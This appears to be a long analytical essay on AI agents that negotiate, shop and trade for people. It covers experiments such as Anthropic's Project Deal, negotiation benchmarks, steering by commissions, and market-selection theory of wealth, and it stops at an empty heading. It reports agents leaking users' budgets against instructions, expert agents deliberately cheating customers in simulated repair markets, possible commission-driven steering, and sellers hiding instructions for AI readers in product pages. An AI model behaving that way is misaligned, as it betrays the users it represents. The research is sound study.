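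Advice is harder to judge than a fund, because a poor result may be bad luck and the client seldom sees what a different adviser would have recommended. A retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities offers a rare chance to measure the effect of advice, because new members could get help from brokers in some years but not in others. The brokers' fees depended on which funds their clients held, so the recommendation that paid the broker most was not necessarily best for the client.

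When brokers were unavailable, the people most likely to want one turned more often to target-date funds, which require no advice. These funds hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift toward bonds as retirement approaches. Brokers' clients took about as much risk as they would have in those funds but earned significantly less. The brokers' fees averaged 0.90% a year, or $450 on $50,000.

The brokers looked more useful when the plan had no target-date funds. Among people who wanted advice, those with a broker were then much less likely to put all their savings in a money market fund, which is very safe but usually grows slowly. Over a working life, a 0.90% fee may cost less than missing the higher returns that shares have historically earned. An AI agent could make such advice much cheaper, but payments from fund companies could bias its recommendations in the same way.

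## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

An AI agent can find a buyer, haggle and accept a price while the person it represents is away, whereas a financial adviser recommends a fund and leaves the decision to the client. That could help people who hate haggling and make some tasks that people now skip worthwhile. MIT IDE, a research center on the digital economy, gives negotiating a lease and comparing insurance policies as examples. But the person then depends on how well the agent bargains and whose interests it serves, and neither is easy to see.

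### A week of trading by Claude

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade employees' belongings (*Project Deal*, 2026). Each of 69 volunteers at its San Francisco office got a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the messaging platform Slack for a week without ever going back to the volunteers for approval.

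Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the recipient already owned. People then met to exchange the goods.

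People with the stronger model got better prices. Anthropic estimates that Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, based on sales of the same items across the four markets. The median price was $12. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. In the real market, people made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases on average. At that rate, having the weaker model would cost someone about $14 on roughly $58 of sales and $58 of purchases.

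The two price effects nearly cancel out. If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only 23 cents, by these estimates. Much of the benefit of a better agent is therefore money the other side loses, and it disappears once the other side upgrades too, just as a trading firm loses its speed advantage when its rivals become as fast. People also made about two more deals when Opus represented them. These could be a real gain, unless Opus agents took the business from Haiku agents.

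Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. They also ranked their results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

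These results are weak evidence that nobody noticed. A 17 to 11 split is consistent with chance, but also with a population in which three quarters of people preferred Opus. Participants ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so some may have cared more about getting the right item than about paying $2 extra for it. The fairness averages could also mislead, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, Haiku's losses in the two roles would pull the ratings in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Still, the loss would be harder to spot in an ordinary market than in the experiment, because the bike's owner would see only the $38.

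The price differences are better established, but they come from one company's models and from colleagues who volunteered to let AI trade for them and had little reason to trick one another. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not control which deals the agents made, so the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Participants mostly liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for something similar.

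### When a stronger model wins

Researchers have run many more negotiations with invented budgets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents based on nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, buyers with a weaker model paid 1–2% more, and sellers with a weaker model got 7–14% less. On a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. However, these averages come from only 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal, and the most expensive items largely determine them.

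Some agents also harmed their own users without the other side needing any skill. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Many buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A firm may therefore not need a predictive model to learn what a customer would pay if the customer's agent reveals it when asked.

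In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, all given the same expert bargaining advice in their instructions. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer, averaged over all opponents. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded enough to close nearly every deal. Against it, buyers using Gemini 2.5 Flash kept less than 12% of the surplus, which would be about $350 of the $3,000 surplus in the earlier car sale example.

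The same experiment included cases with no price that suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, agents based on GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss 11.5% of the time.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a less orderly pattern in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer's and seller's agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer's agent knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in either role. GPT-5.2 took 65% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. But when the top models of three companies faced one another, the results depended heavily on which role each model played.

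| Model | Average share of surplus as buyer | Average share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |

A buyer would do better with Qwen3-Max than with GPT-5.2, but a seller would do much worse. Within the Qwen family, more capable models bargained less hard as sellers. When the same model represented both sides, the buyer took 91% of the surplus with Qwen3-Max and 53% with the weakest Qwen model. Liang and Xu conclude that a company's bargaining style can matter more than a model's ability. But their tests between companies used only top models, so they show that similarly advanced models bargain differently, not that one company's weak model can beat another's strong one.

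Ability mattered more for avoiding blunders. The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions not to, while the top tier never did. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each contract's profit. For a consumer, a few lines of ordinary code could likewise reject any price above the budget, even if the agent had agreed to it.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models in a game in which groups of three traded colored chips. Each player had different private values for the colors, so trades could benefit both sides. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the highest possible gain and language models up to 62%. A program written for the game reached up to 80% by making self-interested offers, many of which the other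 players rejected.

The groups reached similar totals through different behavior. Language models made cautious offers that left a lot for others, and other copies of the model usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. Each group contained only people or only one kind of program, so the experiment cannot show who gains when a person bargains with a machine. An agent that concedes easily may do well among its copies and badly against a stubborn human. Another limitation is that the language models date from 2024.

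### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, better instructions did not seem to make up for having a weaker model. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be due to chance.

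*Agentic Interactions*, by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, offers contrary evidence. In their experimental marketplace, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The identity and characteristics of the person who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as the agents' information or code did, and often more. The researchers call the ability to convey one's goals to an agent "machine fluency". According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), this ability varies considerably among people and could become a new source of inequality.

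Prompts also mattered in the contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), where participants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to Liang and Xu, the contest included 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, and the paper identified the strategy in the prompt as a central influence on results.

Differences in the kind of instruction probably explain much of the conflict. Project Deal's participants answered questions in a short chat, and Claude's notes from it became the prompt. "Negotiate hard" gives a capable model little new information. A prompt that specifies the opening offer, the size of each concession and the facts to conceal gives it much more. Even in Project Deal, an asking price served as an instruction, and sellers who named higher prices got more, though they may also have had better things to sell.

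Liang and Xu also varied the agents' patience by telling both how quickly a deal would lose value with delay. An agent with a patience of 0.9 values $100 in the next round at $90 now, while one with a patience of 0.4 values it at $40. In the tests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers took about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Patience affected the split more than any other factor in the main experiment, but it accounted for only about 14% of the variation.

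A round of bargaining between agents takes seconds, so even someone in a hurry can tell an agent to bargain patiently. An agent can also start early and talk to many sellers at once. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. But in the experiment, each agent had accurate information about the other's patience. A real counterparty has no reason to believe an agent just because it says it can wait, and a dealership would especially doubt the claim if the customer's broken car were in its workshop.

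The tests also measure success differently. In some, agents negotiate only a price, so a better bargainer gets a better price. In others, they also choose a quantity, and a good choice increases the total surplus, so stronger models can create more value without keeping more of it. The top models in Liang and Xu's tests achieved 99% of the possible surplus, compared with 91% for the weakest tier. The profit rate on completed sales can also mislead, because it leaves out failed negotiations. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the highest such rate but closed so few sales that its total profit suffered.

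### Good prices for bad repairs

An agent that gets a low price can still make a bad deal if the seller also decides what the buyer needs, as mechanics, doctors and lawyers often do. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using four expert agents and four customer agents based on GPT-5.1.

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and fixing either is worth $1,000 to its owner. A basic repair costs the mechanic $200 but fixes only the small problem. A full repair costs $600 and fixes both. The owner can see which repair the mechanic does but not which one the car needs. A mechanic who charges $300 for the basic repair and $700 for the full one earns $100 either way and has no reason to lie. A mechanic who charges $400 and $600 earns $200 on the basic repair and nothing on the full one, so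 it is more profitable to do the basic repair whichever problem the car has. Both mechanics' prices average $500, but the owner gains an average of $500 from the first mechanic and only $100 from the second.

Customers' agents in the simulations looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the difference between the prices implied about the expert's incentives. In single encounters, most markets broke down. Over 16 rounds, most customers' agents started using the experts as prices fell, but the experts' agents kept cheating them. Customers took part more often than people do in similar laboratory markets, and paid less.

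Letting customers recognize dishonest experts from earlier rounds helped little. In single encounters, a liability rule that forced experts to fix the problem helped much more. It led all the customers to enter the market, although experts could still overcharge them. Instructing the experts' agents to value fairness or total welfare nearly eliminated deliberate undertreatment. But a customer can't write the mechanic's instructions, and a mechanic who profits from cheating has little reason to write them that way. All the agents used the same model, and customers with a better one might be less easily misled by the prices.

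### Choosing an agent when quality is hidden

People who use an AI agent to overcome an informational disadvantage face another one when choosing the agent. A model may bargain well as a seller but badly as a buyer, do well against one opponent but not another, or get better results when someone else writes its instructions. Users see the final price but not what a better agent would have got. If they can't tell good agents from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and developers have less reason to offer it, as in Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

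In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with low-quality AI systems, or "lemons". Their 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each of 30 decisions, they could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high score on its label, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in tests and failed in use.

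The researchers expected people to answer about 55% of the questions correctly on their own. The table gives the chance that a system answers correctly, calculated from the experiment's design, and the measured benefit of the labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Correct, any system | Correct, system with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
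| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

With six lemons, people should use a system only if it has a high score, because four of the six high-scoring systems are sound. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems is sound, so people should rely on themselves. Participants did not fully work this out. Those without labels used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. Labels did not change how often people used AI, but helped them choose better systems.

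Another group faced nine lemons but had complete information, so they could always identify the good system. They still gave it only 58% of the decisions, and as a result got an average of about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the reasons were overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust.

Choosing a bargaining agent is probably harder than the task in the experiment, where participants found out after every decision whether they were right. The owner of a bike that sold for $38 gets no such feedback, and someone who buys a house every ten years has almost no chance to learn.

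Shopping agents make some mistakes that users can see. Visa tested 22 agents using another AI agent as the shopper, which volunteered some of its requirements and kept others back until asked. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two best agents, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time, compared with about 57% overall. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The exact ranking means little because each agent made only 15 trips, so the gap between 82% and 76% is about one trip.

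Paying more seemed to help. The five agents that were most expensive to run succeeded 67% of the time on average, and the five cheapest 50%. But the test measured whether an agent found a suitable product, not whether it got a good price or favored a particular shop.

### Who pays the agent and who lets it in

An agent that bargains well can still work against its user. Shahidi and colleagues expect that many agents could be free, because copying software costs almost nothing. Providers would then fund them through advertising or bundle them with phones or delivery services. Suppose an agent finds the same laptop for $785 at one shop and $800 at another, and the second shop pays the agent's provider a 5% commission. Sending the user to the second shop costs the user $15 and earns the provider $40. Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale creates this kind of incentive.

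Users can't easily tell whether an agent that buys the wrong product was steered toward it or made a mistake. Agents in Visa's test bought many unsuitable products with no sign that anyone had paid for this, so one bad purchase doesn't prove steering. Finding evidence would require comparing many users' purchases, much as London's Uber drivers had to pool their records to find out how their pay had changed. Sellers may also influence an agent without paying its provider, for example by writing product pages for AI readers or hiding instructions in those pages.

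Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform provides to its customers, as a bowling alley provides shoes. A shop's own agent can draw on the shop's data and has fewer technical problems, but it may favor products the shop wants to sell and ignore cheaper offers elsewhere. A user's own agent can compare shops, but only if they give it access.

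Many websites have reasons to keep AI agents out. Automated visitors add to a website's costs without looking at its advertisements, and a shop loses the chance to steer customers directly. Shahidi and colleagues describe platforms that restrict outside agents through lawsuits, terms of service and files listing the pages automated visitors should avoid. Some agents can get around these barriers by browsing like a person or running on the user's own device. As a compromise, the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a way for website owners to charge automated visitors for access.

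If a shop blocks outside agents, its customers have to bargain unaided or rely on an agent that the shop controls. The shop could thus regain much of the advantage that customers hoped to escape by using their own agents.

### Testing, loyalty and a right of access

Independent tests could show users how good an agent is. The lemons experiment suggests that even an imperfect label helps, as long as bad agents do not dominate the market. But a single score would be a poor measure of bargaining, since Qwen3-Max performed so differently as a buyer and as a seller. A useful test would report prices in each role against several opponents and check whether the agent reveals its user's budget. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) covers privacy and consent as well as bargaining. Developers could still tune their agents to do well on a known test, so testers would have to keep changing the opponents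 and products.

Even with better information, some people may sensibly settle for a weaker agent. If the stronger model cost $20 more a month, a user who saved $2.45 on each purchase would need about eight purchases a month to break even. A 2% saving on one $30,000 car would cover the extra cost for two and a half years. People who buy often or buy expensive things therefore have the most reason to pay for the stronger model. Competition could narrow the gap between agents, since Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing power to diminish at some point.

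A legal duty of loyalty would address providers' incentives. It could require a provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own commissions, and to record the offers its agent considered and the payments it received. Without such records, the duty might achieve little. US brokers already have a duty of best execution, but several kept sending orders to more expensive wholesalers. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't make an agent better at bargaining. Haiku agents in Project Deal had no reason to favor the other side, but their users still got worse prices.

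Liability could cover some of those failures. Roberts notes that it is unclear who should pay when an agent makes a purchase its user did not want. Making providers pay for clear breaches, such as exceeding a stated budget, would be fairly easy because the instruction and the purchase are on record. But a court could hardly decide that an agent should have sold a bike for $65 instead of $38.

A right to use one's own agent would stop shops from choosing the customer's representative. Shahidi and colleagues argue that regulators should require platforms to work with outside agents, but they warn that unpaid access could discourage platforms from investing in good data. A modest fee per visit would answer much of that objection, but the right would need a limit on fees, because a shop could otherwise charge enough to keep outside agents away. Shops would also need to be able to exclude agents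 that commit fraud or overload their sites.

The right would do little for someone whose agent reveals their budget at the first question. But without the right, a shop could turn away even a loyal and well-tested agent, so the other two protections depend on it wherever customers have few places to shop. Users could also keep the final decision for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares agents that negotiate alone with AI advisers and coaches, which leave the bargaining to the person. An adviser on the user's own phone doesn't need the shop's permission, but users then have to do the haggling themselves, and avoiding that is the main attraction of an agent.

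## How small losses compound into a smaller share of wealth

A person can ignore a single small loss, such as their AI agent paying $2.45 too much for a secondhand lamp. But losing even a small fraction of their savings every day matters, because each loss leaves less money to grow. The long-run effect depends less on the size of one loss than on how often losses recur and whether they rise with the person's wealth.

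Races between fast firms cost London investors about 0.5 basis points of the amount traded. An investor with $50,000 who trades the whole amount once a year loses $2.50, or 0.005%. A day trader who trades the whole amount on each of 250 days a year loses $625, or 1.25%. After 30 years, the investor would have 0.15% less than without this cost, and the day trader 31% less. Trading cost Taiwan's individual investors 3.8 percentage points a year, which over 30 years would leave them with roughly two thirds less.

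Losses from bargaining mostly add up instead of multiplying. Suppose someone sells a car for $1,300 too little every ten years, which averages $130 a year. If they could have invested that $130 each year at 4%, they would be about $7,300 poorer after 30 years. That is a serious loss for a household with little saved, but it does not grow with the household's wealth.

### When wealth moves to people with better beliefs

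In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms that fail to maximize profits lose resources, and other economists applied similar reasoning to investors. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) call this idea the market selection hypothesis, which holds that trading gradually moves wealth to people who make better decisions.

Formal proofs came much later, in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). The proofs apply to complete markets, where traders can buy claims that pay out if a particular event happens, for every possible event. If all traders are equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, only those whose beliefs are nearest the truth keep a lasting share of wealth, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

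Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. An AI trader estimates this chance correctly, while a person estimates it at 50%. Each starts with $100 and divides all of it between "yes" and "no" claims in proportion to their estimates, so the AI trader puts $60 on yes and the person puts $50. Together they spend $110 of their $200 on yes, so a yes claim that pays $1 costs 55 cents.

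If the event happens, the AI trader ends the round with $109.09 and the person with $90.91. If it doesn't, the AI trader has $88.89 and the person $111.11. The ratio of the AI trader's wealth to the person's is multiplied by 1.2 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second. Its logarithm therefore rises by an average of

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the person's relative wealth typically halves in about 34 rounds.

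| Rounds | Person's typical share of combined wealth | Chance that the person is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 37% |
| 34 | About a third | 25% |
| 100 | 12% | 18% |
| 250 | Under 1% | 5% |

The figure of 0.020 is the Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how far the person's belief is from the truth. To win, the AI trader only has to be closer to the truth than the person by this measure. An overconfident AI trader that put the chance at 70% would be slightly further from the truth than the person, and its wealth relative to the person's would halve in about 280 rounds.

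As the AI trader grows richer, the price of a yes claim rises from 55 cents toward the correct price of 60 cents. Once the price reaches 60 cents, the person no longer loses money on average, but still falls behind because they take unnecessary risk. An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, yet it turns $100 into $75. The person's bets have the same effect on a smaller scale.

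When the price is correct, this kind of loss falls quickly as people bet less. Someone who put only a tenth of their wealth into such bets and avoided risk with the rest would take about 3,300 rounds to lose half their relative wealth, instead of 34. If a single counterparty sets a poor price, however, betting a tenth as much reduces the loss only to about a tenth.

Some economists have argued that less accurate traders could survive as a group because a few would have great luck. Blume and Easley reply that if each trader's share eventually shrinks toward zero, the group's share must too, however many traders there are. But this can take a very long time. If thousands of people bet on separate events at correct prices, their combined wealth could hold up for many rounds while most of them got poorer and a lucky few got rich.

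### How to keep up without knowing more

The person in the example can stop falling behind without learning the true probability. If they split their $100 according to market prices, with $55 on yes and $45 on no, they would get back $100 whatever happened. Buying an index fund applies the same principle to shares.

Saving more can also make up for worse beliefs. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, ln β − D. In the example, β is the fraction of wealth the trader keeps invested each round, and D is how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If the AI trader's owner spends 5% of their wealth each round, the person can keep up by spending about 3%. This is feasible if a round lasts a year, but nobody can save an extra 2% of their wealth every day.

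Under the same formula, even households with perfectly accurate beliefs can lose share. If a household spends 4% of its wealth a year and a fund earning the same return reinvests everything, the household's wealth relative to the fund's would halve in about 17 years. Wages would slow the decline. People also accumulate wealth in order to spend it, so part of this gap is a choice and not a harm.

Staying out of the market protects people only if there is no reward for taking part. In the betting example, one trader's gain is the other's loss, so someone who refuses to bet gives up nothing. But shares have historically earned more than savings accounts. If shares returned 5% a year and a savings account 1%, a saver who avoided shares would have half as much after about 18 years as one who invested the same amount in them. For most long-term savers, refusing to own shares because AI traders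 are better informed would probably cost far more than owning an index fund alongside them.

### Where the theory breaks down

The proofs require a market for every risk, but in reality many risks have no market. Blume and Easley give an example in which an overoptimistic investor beats a well-informed one because a market is missing. The two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period, but the optimist expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The informed investor cannot bet against this mistake, and their share of the pair's wealth falls from one half to 2.5% by the tenth period. If the two could bet on the asset's return, the optimist's share would shrink instead.

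Coury finds that in incomplete markets, traders with a range of beliefs can survive, including some who are permanently wrong, however patient they all are. Missing markets also protect people's future wages. In the complete-market model, a trader with a steady income can end up consuming almost nothing because they have already sold their claims to that income. Real people generally cannot sell thirty years of future wages to cover losing bets, so a bad trader with a job can keep adding to their savings.

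These gaps might justify deliberate limits on trading. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) considers markets where traders disagree about the facts, and proposes a way to compare unrestricted trading with trading under borrowing limits or transaction costs. A borrowing limit prevents someone with mistaken beliefs from betting money they don't have, though it also stops people borrowing for better reasons.

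The theorem also concerns people with wrong beliefs, who are not quite the same as people with less information. An uninformed person who knows their limits can learn from prices. *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) studies how traders' ways of gathering information affect their chances of survival. In a later version, as Blume and Easley describe it, better-informed traders drive out others under some conditions, but the result also depends on the amount of noise in the market. Blume and Easley cite other research in which informed traders have to pay for their information and uninformed ones survive. In 2008, Blume and Easley thought there was still little to say about market selection when traders' information differs. The 34-round calculation is therefore best read as the loss from repeatedly betting on a mistaken belief, not as a forecast for everyone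 who knows less than an AI agent.

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) shows that traders with mistaken beliefs can affect prices even when they own almost nothing. A 2004 draft by Kogan and colleagues gives the example of a share that usually pays a good dividend but occasionally pays very little. A trader with negligible wealth who buys claims to income in those bad outcomes can push the share price down from 50 cents to about 25. Income is so scarce in those outcomes that even a small purchase has a large effect on the price of these claims. This influence gives the trader little practical power, since they cannot use it to buy a house or turn down a job.

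### Why richer investors earn more

It is hard to tell whether better information helps investors earn more in practice, because better-informed investors also tend to be richer, take more risk and spread their money more widely, any of which could raise their returns. The best evidence comes from records that let researchers separate some of these causes, but none of it involves AI agents.

*Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?* (Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish, 2019) analyzes a random sample of 200,000 Indian share accounts from 2002 to 2011. Over that period, the tenth-percentile account value fell from $71 to $60, while the ninetieth-percentile value rose from $7,274 to $19,258. Differences in investment returns explained 84% of the increase in inequality between accounts.

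| Monthly averages | Smallest tenth of accounts | Largest tenth of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies held | 1.6 | 28.9 |
| Ordinary average return above a safe rate | 2.99% | 1.70% |
| Typical variation in returns | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| Average return after allowing for compounding | 0.72% | 1.10% |

The smallest accounts had higher average returns than larger ones but grew more slowly, because their owners typically held shares in only one or two companies and their returns swung widely. Such swings reduce growth even when the average return stays the same. A 50% gain and a 50% loss average to zero, but together they turn $100 into $75. Slightly over half of the effect of returns on inequality came from luck, as some of these concentrated accounts rose sharply and others lost most of their value. The rest came from the larger accounts' faster growth.

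Skill at choosing shares may have helped the largest accounts, but the evidence is weak. After Campbell and colleagues allowed for the kinds of shares each group held, the largest accounts beat the smallest by 0.57 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.46, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A cheap, diversified fund would have addressed the main problem without making anyone better informed. Campbell and colleagues attribute richer investors' higher returns in Sweden, where funds are common, mainly to their willingness to take more stock-market risk.

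Norway provides broader data because its wealth tax requires people to report what they own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) covers the whole taxpaying population from 2005 to 2015. The average annual return on net worth was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of wealth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of this gap has nothing to do with information, because people with large debts and few assets can have very negative returns on the little they own, while many of the richest own private businesses.

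Fagereng and colleagues looked for an effect of knowledge on the returns from bank deposits. The Norwegian government insures deposits of up to about $260,000, so risk should not explain differences in the interest people earn on them. Yet some people earned persistently higher interest than others. More educated people tended to use banks that paid better rates, which suggests that some of the difference came from knowing which banks paid more.

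But an extra year of schooling directly raised the interest rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, or $1 a year on a $10,000 deposit. Deposits twice as large earned about 0.26 points more, or $26 a year on $10,000. Banks may pay more to customers they especially want to keep, although Fagereng and colleagues still found lasting differences between individuals after accounting for large loans and total wealth.

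Education mattered more for borrowing. People with a university degree in economics or finance paid about half a percentage point less interest than people who finished their education at high school, a difference of about $1,000 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Fagereng and colleagues think the better educated know more about which lenders are cheap. An honest AI agent could give anyone this advantage, since comparing published mortgage rates is easier than beating a trading firm at forecasting share prices.

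### When better technology helps the informed most

Better tools may widen the gap between investors even when everyone has equal access to them. *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) models a market in which some investors can process more information than others. In the model, inequality in investment income grows as information technology improves, even if everyone's ability to process information improves at the same rate.

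In the model, better-informed investors buy more of an asset when it is likely to do well, which raises its price. Less-informed investors then find that asset less attractive and move into safer ones. They lose little to informed traders there, but they fall behind partly because they miss the higher returns that risky assets tend to earn.

In a 2015 draft of the study, Kacperczyk and colleagues used US data to set the model's parameters. Sophisticated investors earned about 2.8 percentage points a year more than others in the model and about 3 points more in the data. If both groups reinvested everything, a 3-point gap would halve the less sophisticated group's wealth relative to the other group's in about 24 years. Among US households with financial investments, the richest tenth's investment income rose from 61 times that of the poorer half in 1989 to 129 times in 2013.

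The model fits this rise well, but that does not prove information caused the rise. Kacperczyk and colleagues used investors' initial wealth as a stand-in for their sophistication, so we cannot tell from the US figures how a poor investor with excellent information would do. Differences in saving could also have contributed. The Norwegian deposits provide cleaner evidence that knowledge matters, though only for a small part of most people's finances.

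### Who keeps an AI trader's gains

An AI trader generally cannot own what it earns. The account belongs to a person or firm, so when a human trader loses money to an AI trader, the gain goes to other people. Which people get it depends on who owns the account, who supplies the model and how the supplier charges for it.

A trading firm that builds its own model and trades its own money keeps all the gains left after paying for computing, data and staff. If it also reinvests most of its profits, it has both advantages in Blume and Easley's survival index: accurate beliefs and a high savings rate. Its owners could then grow steadily richer relative to households, as long as rivals don't copy the model.

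A flat fee for renting an AI model takes a larger share of the gains from a small account than from a large one. Suppose an AI agent costs $240 a year and adds two percentage points to its user's annual return. A user with $100,000 gains $2,000 and keeps $1,760 after the fee, while a user with $5,000 gains $100 and ends up $140 worse off. A fee of 1% of assets would leave both users better off, but the supplier would take half of everyone's gain.

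Competition between users of AI agents could leave the supplier with most of the benefit. If millions of people rented similar agents, the agents would compete away much of the extra return, as in the model by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, but users would still have to pay for their subscriptions. They might keep paying because anyone who canceled could do worse than the rest. Competition between suppliers would limit this by pushing fees down toward the cost of running the agents.

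If the supplier is a listed company, some of its profit may return to the public through index funds, including to savers who never use its agent. Someone with $5,000 in such a fund gets a twentieth as much as someone with $100,000, and someone with no savings gets nothing. Fagereng and colleagues cite an estimate that the richest 0.1% of Americans hold about 20% of the country's net worth, so share ownership would still spread the gains very unevenly.

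## From worse bargains to less economic power

A household can fall behind the owners of an AI trading firm in wealth and still live much as it likes. Wealth is only one part of economic agency. Economic agency is the ability to command resources, choose among real alternatives, refuse terms and judge whether a deal is good.

### What each outcome takes away

A woodworker who sells tables to a shop in her town commands resources if her income covers timber and rent with something left over. She has a real alternative if another shop would pay nearly as much. She can refuse a low offer if she has enough savings to wait, and she can judge an offer if she knows what similar tables sell for. Losing one of these advantages can weaken the others, since a second shop is little use to her if she needs the money today.

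| Part of her agency | If she loses steadily | If she stops trading | If an AI agent deals for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command of resources | Falls with each deal | She loses the gain from trade | May rise, minus fees |
| Real alternatives | Little change at first | One market fewer | More, unless a platform controls access |
| Power to refuse | Shrinks as savings run down | She uses it, but may need the income | Passes to the agent unless she keeps the final say |
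| Ability to judge a deal | Stays poor if losses are hard to see | Fades as her knowledge of prices ages | Fades unless the agent shows her the other offers |

Representation has the least predictable effects, because an agent can find more buyers and still misread what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of potential partners but represent their users slightly inaccurately. In this model, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person when a good match depends on many traits.

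Such mistakes can also affect the wider economy. According to Hadfield and Koh, the mistakes cancel out in market prices if there are many buyers and their agents err independently. If the agents share a bias, such as a preference for one marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want. But in other research they cite, agents' mistakes push prices down so far that consumers end up better off.

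*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Paying too much for insurance is at most a mild case of incapacitation, so a larger loss of power needs an additional cause.

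### Why institutions serve the people they need

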